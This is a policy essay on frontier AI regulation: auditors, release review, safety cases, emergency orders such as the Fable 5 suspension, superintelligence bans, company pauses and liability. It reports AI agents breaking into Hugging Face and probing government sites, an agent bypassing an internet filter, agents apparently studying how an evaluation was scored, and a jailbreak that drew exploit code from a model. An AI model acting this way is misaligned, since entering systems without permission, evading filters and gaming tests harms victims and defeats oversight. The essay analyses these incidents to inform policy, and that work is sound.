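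The supply of experts may be an even tighter limit. Most people who understand frontier AI safety work for the developers, as a Fortune article (2026) noted in arguing for an independent profession. The article was optimistic that the FRONTIER Act would create steady demand and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) was more cautious about the bill's June predecessor. It warned that certified assessors and some necessary evaluation methods did not yet exist and would take years to develop, while the draft could displace state laws much sooner. Drafters can avoid that gap by keeping state audit rules in force until IVOs are ready to replace them.

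New verifiers will probably have to recruit from the companies they assess. Miles Brundage, who directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Such experience helps auditors know where to look, but they may be judging former colleagues or future employers. A waiting period before an auditor can join a client would help, though it would make recruitment harder.

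### What auditors can see

Companies usually give outside evaluators limited access, information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. The lowest is a review of a system within a fixed period. At the highest, auditors verify continuously and use methods that would work even against deliberate deception. Under this scheme, a developer that said it had "passed an audit" would have to state the level.

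Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. AVERI and Google tested a way for an evaluator to examine a model without revealing its questions to Google, according to MINT Lab. Google researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations. Such a method can protect the questions, but an auditor still needs access to the company's records and staff to learn how the company uses a model internally.

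Under the FRONTIER Act, both auditors and IVOs would get timely access to records, personnel and systems. But a developer could forbid a compliance auditor from copying documents or even taking notes, which would make a long, complicated audit difficult. Restrictions on an IVO would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would have to disclose any important limit in its report. Requiring disclosure is sensible because readers can then give less weight to an assessment if the IVO could not see relevant evidence.

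### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If the IVO had met its obligations and followed the department's rules, courts could not find willful misconduct.

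The argument for immunity is that no small organization could pay the damages for a disaster that killed thousands of people, so few would accept the work without immunity. Fear of lawsuits might also make an IVO reject safe models. But immunity removes one of the main reasons for a private auditor to be careful, and the bill does little to replace it. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. Aside from penalties under general laws against lying to the government, a dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its license.

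The threat of losing its license would give every IVO a reason to recommend more corrections than necessary. The department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. If developers could freely ignore these recommendations, the reports might fill with warnings that mostly protected the IVO.

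A better rule would cap an IVO's liability at an amount it could insure and let victims sue for gross negligence. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurers assessing them would lose their own money if they judged badly.

### Approval before release

Supporters of release review often have drug approval in mind. In the United States, a drug company has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress adopted the present system in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for better evidence.

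Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about its product and wants to sell it. It also lets the government act before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. The consumer group Public Knowledge wants binding rules for evaluating models during development, before release and afterwards, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

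The main drawback is delay. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new drug rules had cut the number of new medicines reaching the American market by more than half. Other economists attribute part of the decline to other causes, but patients can die waiting for a useful drug. Licensing can also protect established companies, which can afford the process better than newcomers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in a September paper that AI oversight could create such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

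A drug is also easier to license than a model. Its chemical composition stays the same after approval, and a clinical trial measures its effects on people similar to future patients. Developers update their models often, and the people most likely to cause a catastrophe will look for uses that no evaluator thought of. A license given at release would also not prevent accidents inside the company before then. Release review therefore seems most useful for open-weight models and models with a new dangerous ability, where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

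The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require a narrower review. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this review in the NSA's place.

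A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it may also make reviewers careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. Under the Gottheimer bill, an overworked agency could let a model through by failing to respond before the deadline. A drafter could let the agency extend the review period once more if it gave written reasons.

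### Making the developer argue for safety

A regulator that reviews models also has to decide what a developer must submit. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that an AI model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that the developer's controls would stop it or that the model can be trusted not to attempt one. A developer arguing inability might claim, for example, that its model cannot guide a beginner through making a virus. It would support this with test results, but would also have to show that the testers had drawn out the model's full abilities and that no cheap modification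 would greatly increase them. A reviewer who finds one weak step can reject the whole argument.

Safety cases suit a new technology because regulators do not have to specify every test in advance. They also require a developer to state its assumptions. If a developer's argument depended on its cyber safeguards, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra, the developer would have to show that those safeguards work against people trying to get around them. Arguments based on tests are harder to rely on because a model that studies its tests may behave differently in them than in use. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

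A long document can also create false confidence. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork, so they missed the danger. An AI developer that has already scheduled a release would be tempted to do the same. A regulator could counter this by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe and publishing as much of both arguments as security allows.

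### Government testing and evaluators inside the company

The United States already has a voluntary version of release review. Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, federal agencies are to set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the November elections do not rescind the order. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also has voluntary testing agreements with developers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to question how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

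Voluntary testing can find serious problems. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra revealed the unrequested attacks that the model carried out in simulation. But the institute could not have stopped the release. OpenAI began the rollout 25 days before the public learned of the results on September 28, though the company may have known them earlier and taken them into account. A law could at least require developers to publish a summary of government test results, or a reason for withholding them, by the release date.

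In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company could see failures soon after they happen, before a model is ready for release. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach sooner than the company did, which took eight weeks.

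The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement a developer's own but cannot replace them, and its members remain responsible for their internal tests. This is reasonable because an outside evaluator will rarely know a model as well as the people who built it. But working closely with a company can also weaken an evaluator's judgment. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had missed problems before the financial crisis, and found that its bank supervisors had often deferred to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, although each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

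Miranda Bogen of CDT, who wants to know what happens when evaluators find a problem, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whether to act and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. A law could let the company choose its own corrections but give evaluators the right to report serious dangers directly to the government. It could also require the company to explain publicly why it dismissed such a danger.

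## Deciding who may stop a model, and on what grounds

An outside evaluator who finds a serious danger still needs someone with the power to stop the model. No US law explicitly gives an official that power, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to stop a model.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a few partners who use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software flaws in response and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report within days.

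At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

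Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls still applied to everyone else. He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

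The order rested on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Mayer Brown considered both uses new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

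Members of Congress asked in a letter whether the department had followed the notice procedure that the first provision requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

### Was the order justified?

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Mayer Brown accepted that this fear had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. If the safeguards on such a model fail, a government cannot wait months for Congress to pass a law. Defenders of the order can also point out that it led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards within three weeks.

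Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. Every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

A bypass that produces harmless material may still be dangerous, since someone might use it to get worse material. Anthropic answered that it had set its filters to block many safe requests as a precaution, and that the Amazon technique got only those through. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with access to the other models could check the comparison. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders check its account.

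Critics objected more to the procedure than to the decision. The law firm Spencer Fane objected that Anthropic had no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that its customers had no say. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Because the government had not published its reasons, it could not easily rebut this suspicion, even if it was false.

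Export law also restricted access by nationality, which was the wrong criterion. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. If the problem was a broken safeguard, a sensible order would have restricted cyber tasks for all users until Anthropic fixed the safeguard.

Anthropic has since proposed four questions for judging a bypass: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A legislature could use similar questions to define when an official may intervene. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on at least the first question.

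### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the US House text of July 22, would create one. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would apply to every frontier developer, including those with almost no revenue.

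The secretary would have to put the facts and reasons in writing. An order could be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a certain safeguard is missing. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, describe the fix. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, new models trained largely on the model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by retraining.

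In an emergency the secretary could issue a provisional order first, on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too close. If the developer received a provisional order on March 1 and asked for a hearing on the last permitted day, the timetable would be:

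| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 11 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| April 10 | The secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for 90 days each, but every renewal would require a new written finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to lift an order once its conditions were met or the danger was no longer imminent, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

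The bill allows only limited court review. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, it seems no court could ever decide whether it had been lawful.

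The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before any judge reviewed them. The developer would still have been better off than Anthropic was in June. It could have demanded the government's evidence at a hearing, and the secretary would have had to justify the order there, although the hearing officer could be the secretary's appointee. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. A drafter could close most of the remaining gap by letting a court review a provisional order after ten days, in private if necessary.

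The ground for an order is also loosely defined. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that a present chance of a distant disaster is enough. A court would probably expect the disaster to be close, since "imminent" would otherwise add almost nothing. The secretary must apply the department's published technical methods to the case, but only if there are any, which gives the department a reason not to publish them.

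Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors presumably wanted to prevent another Fable 5 order. But Lutnick's stated reason for that order was that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the model, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that section 8 does not apply. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify which restrictions export law allows on models that people use remotely.

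### Other powers to stop a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine one that refuses. It may first hold a structured dialogue and make the developer's promises binding. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar bargain in June, but through private letters. The Commission can act against a danger that builds up slowly, because it does not have to find that a disaster is imminent. However, its power to restrict a model concerns the European market, so it would do little about a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

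According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Waiting for an incident makes wrongful shutdowns less likely, but it doesn't protect the first victims. Requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems is useful whatever conditions the law sets for ordering a shutdown. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off within hours, but not for only some users, so lawmakers might also require developers to be able to disable single functions or block access for particular groups of users.

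Senator Mark Warner's outline of the SAFE AI Act includes government testing and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. The ban might have covered tools built on the Amazon technique, but it would need an exception for researchers who look for such weaknesses in order to report them. Unlike an emergency order, the discussion draft's power to limit how fast a developer's models improve would be meant to give society time to prepare for abilities that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. The government would need a measure of capability precise enough to enforce that limit.

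| Law or bill | Ground for stopping a model | What the government could stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | Possible diversion to foreign military intelligence | Use by foreign nationals | Commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training, release or internal use | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | Availability on the EU market | European Commission |
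| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | Operation of the system | Homeland security secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or advanced AI without approval | Development and release | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on September 23, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy advanced models. The department could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face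 a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

The sponsors argue that companies are losing control of models far weaker than the ones they intend to build, citing the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If a system could permanently escape human control, nobody could sue its developer afterwards or learn from the accident in time to prevent another, so the law would have to act first. Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

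Critics can first object that it is unclear what the bill would ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, they had narrowed this to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to a release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring list more concrete criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down.

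OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems without permission. The ban would cover models that companies sell today if one such ability were enough, but it might cover no models if a system needed all of them. The sponsors could reply that legislatures often set a general standard and let an agency work out the tests. That is a fair answer for a licensing rule but a weaker one for a crime with a 20-year sentence, because people have to know beforehand what is illegal.

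Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a narrower bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more capable AI. The bill would cover a single ability, but where that ability begins is also unclear, because developers already use models to help build the next ones.

Enforcement is the second difficulty. A ban based on ability could come too late to prevent the system it forbids, because a system can be tested only after it is trained. The temporary pause partly solves this by stopping development earlier, and punishing only reckless conduct protects developers who are honestly surprised by what their system can do. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, but a better training method is harder to track than uranium because it can be copied in seconds. Inspectors would do best to monitor large data centers, which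 are hard to hide.

In March, Sanders had tried a related approach with a bill that would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safety legislation (U.S. Senate, 2026). Officials can easily see whether someone is building a data center, but such a moratorium would leave existing chips running and delay data centers unrelated to frontier models.

The third objection is that a ban would give China the lead. This could defeat the ban's purpose if work moved to less careful developers abroad. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and American companies account for 0.8 percentage points of it. If a ban stopped their work completely, the chance would fall to 0.2%. If half the work moved abroad to equally careful developers, it would fall to 0.6%. But if the foreign developers were less careful and the same work became twice as dangerous,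 the chance would stay at 1%.

So the objection depends on how much work would move and who would do it. The bill would use export controls and international agreements to limit both. Scarce chips would limit how much work could move quickly, but an agreement would need other governments to accept it and a way to check that they comply. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, but no company can meet that condition by itself.

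The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times, and President Trump could veto it if the next Congress passes it.

### When companies stopped on their own

Developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

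OpenAI went further in September, announcing that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and resume training only once it was confident in new safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so outsiders could not be sure why OpenAI had paused.

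Sanders's office claimed on September 3 that no company had taken meaningful steps to back up its promises to halt. That was too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work. These pauses show that a developer can stop quickly. They are much weaker evidence about a long halt, because most known pauses lasted weeks, and each company chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run, so that pause did not keep it out of the market for long.

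Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators, industry coordination on pace, and worldwide cooperation between governments. Anthropic cannot achieve either of the last two alone, because they need the agreement of competitors and foreign governments. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). But competitors that agree to slow down together may face antitrust claims, so even willing companies could need a law to protect them.

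Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Leaving the decision to each company has advantages, because its engineers usually see a problem first and can stop a model without having to prove anything to an official.

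A company has the most reason to stop a model when a fault threatens the company itself, for instance through lawsuits or public embarrassment. That incentive is much weaker when the model sells well and the danger falls on strangers, particularly if a competitor would take the company's customers. Anthropic acknowledged this competitive pressure in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

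President Trump opposed slowing AI down. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, yet his commerce secretary had taken a model away from all its users in a single evening. A president who relies on personal judgment can act faster than one bound by a statute, but developers cannot predict what will provoke an order, and the public cannot tell whether a rival with the same fault would have received one.

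The companies' pauses therefore support a legal power to stop a model, for use only when a developer will not stop voluntarily. They also suggest a less burdensome duty that the FRONTIER Act's incident rules do not include. The law could require a developer that halts training or withdraws a model for safety reasons to tell the government why, and what has to change before it starts again. Officials would then learn about some dangers before they needed an emergency order, and could check whether the developer had kept to its own conditions.

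## Deciding who pays when something goes wrong

An emergency order can prevent further damage, but it does not compensate anyone a model has already harmed. A fine does not either, because the money goes to the government. Victims who want compensation usually have to sue.

Fines and lawsuits both give developers a reason to be careful. The legislature has to set the maximum fine without knowing how much damage a violation might do. Damages in a lawsuit rise with the harm, but only victims who win their case collect them.

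Suppose a $5 million safeguard would eliminate a 10% chance of a $100 million accident. A developer that expects to pay for the accident would buy the safeguard, because it would save $10 million in damages on average. If the developer thinks victims would win only one case in four, the average saving falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it wouldn't buy it.

### Where liability fails

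Liability deters least when a disaster would cost more than the developer is worth. If a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would save the developer's owners only $500 million in expected losses, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Larger fines would not help, since a bankrupt company can't pay them.

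Causation is another obstacle, because civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a model raises the annual chance of a biological attack from 2% to 3%. If an attack happens, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the model. Under the ordinary rule the victims get nothing, although the developer increased the risk by half. Making the developer pay a third of the damage would correct this. American courts did something similar for victims of the drug DES, who could not tell which company had made their pills, but they rarely take this approach.

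Agents make causes even harder to trace. One agent may divide a task among thousands of others, and afterwards nobody can easily reconstruct who decided what, as Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center explains in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

When a criminal misuses a model, courts may hold only the criminal responsible. According to The Fulcrum, the White House's March framework would make this a general rule, so developers would not be liable for misuse by others. Its supporters can point out that nobody blames a carmaker when a bank robber escapes in one of its cars. But a criminal can rarely pay for a disaster, and a developer can make misuse harder. The Institute for Law & AI told a group of senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious misuse. A law could make developers liable for misuse only if their safeguards were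 unreasonably weak.

When an AI agent acts without instructions, it may be unclear whether anyone intended what it did. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over at least $5,000 of losses, but generally only if someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. However, the law does not treat the agent as a separate wrongdoer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity.

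The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, think courts can solve the problem of an AI agent's intent as they do for corporations, which also have no minds. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they would have courts consider factors such as how far an agent went beyond its instructions and whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles. This seems reasonable for deciding who pays damages, but it is too loose to justify sending someone to prison.

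### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. Under product liability, whether the developer pays usually depends on whether the product was defective. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful.

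The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a victim would have to prove under each rule.

| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to prove against OpenAI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless containment of the agents caused its loss | No settled standard of containment; many states limit claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defective product that OpenAI supplied caused its loss | OpenAI had not released the main model involved |
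| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity caused its loss | Courts have not put AI development in this category |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | OpenAI intentionally entered its systems without permission | OpenAI apparently did not intend the break-in |

Product liability law fits chatbots better. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let such claims against a chatbot company go forward. But according to Bexis (2025), a blogger who writes from the defendants' side, no court had yet decided by December 2025 whether a company was liable in the chatbot cases.

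The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Victims alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, but a court could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would not require victims to show an alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable" (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026). That exception could matter for frontier models, because a victim may not be able to show how anyone could have built a safer one.

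The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. This would spare courts from deciding which precautions were reasonable in a field without settled standards. It would also make developers consider whether to release an AI model at all, whereas under negligence they are not liable for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. But developers collect only part of a model's benefits and would pay for all of the catastrophic harm, so they might withhold models that are good for society on balance.

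Companies also use contracts to decide who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot stop someone outside the contract from suing the provider, but it may let the provider recover any damages from a customer much less able to pay. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

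### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make negligence easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. The company could have rebutted that presumption, and the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

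The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that it overlapped with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. That directive also lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect in technically complex cases. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a business in Hugging Face's position.

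### The 2026 bills on agents

Two American proposals respond to the year's break-ins. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

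Under the bill, courts would judge developers largely on whether they took reasonable care rather than on what they intended. OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities when they attacked Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. A court would mainly have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable steps to contain them.

The same standard is harsher in a criminal case. A developer that only "had reason to know" may have been careless, and American law rarely imprisons people for carelessness unless someone dies. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Most frontier models can now do some hacking, so nearly every developer would have reason to know. The bill would be fairer if it kept this standard for damages and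 required recklessness for prison sentences.

Representative Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to the Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This matters because the victim of a hack has no contract with the developer. Crowell & Moring describe both proposals as creating new grounds to sue over hacking, so neither would do much for the victims of a biological attack.

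Victims and officials are going to court without waiting for Congress. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for disasters that would bankrupt them. Since nobody could collect full damages after such a disaster, courts would award punitive damages earlier, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

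Suppose releasing a model brings a 1% chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $100 million of expected harm ($1 trillion ÷ 10,000), which the developer does not expect to pay in full. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million in compensation. Before release, the developer expects to pay $101 million on average for the smaller accident (1% × $10.1 billion), which equals the expected harm from both events.

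Weil would let courts award these damages without proof of malice or recklessness. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, so that they could pay a very large award. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer with weak safeguards.

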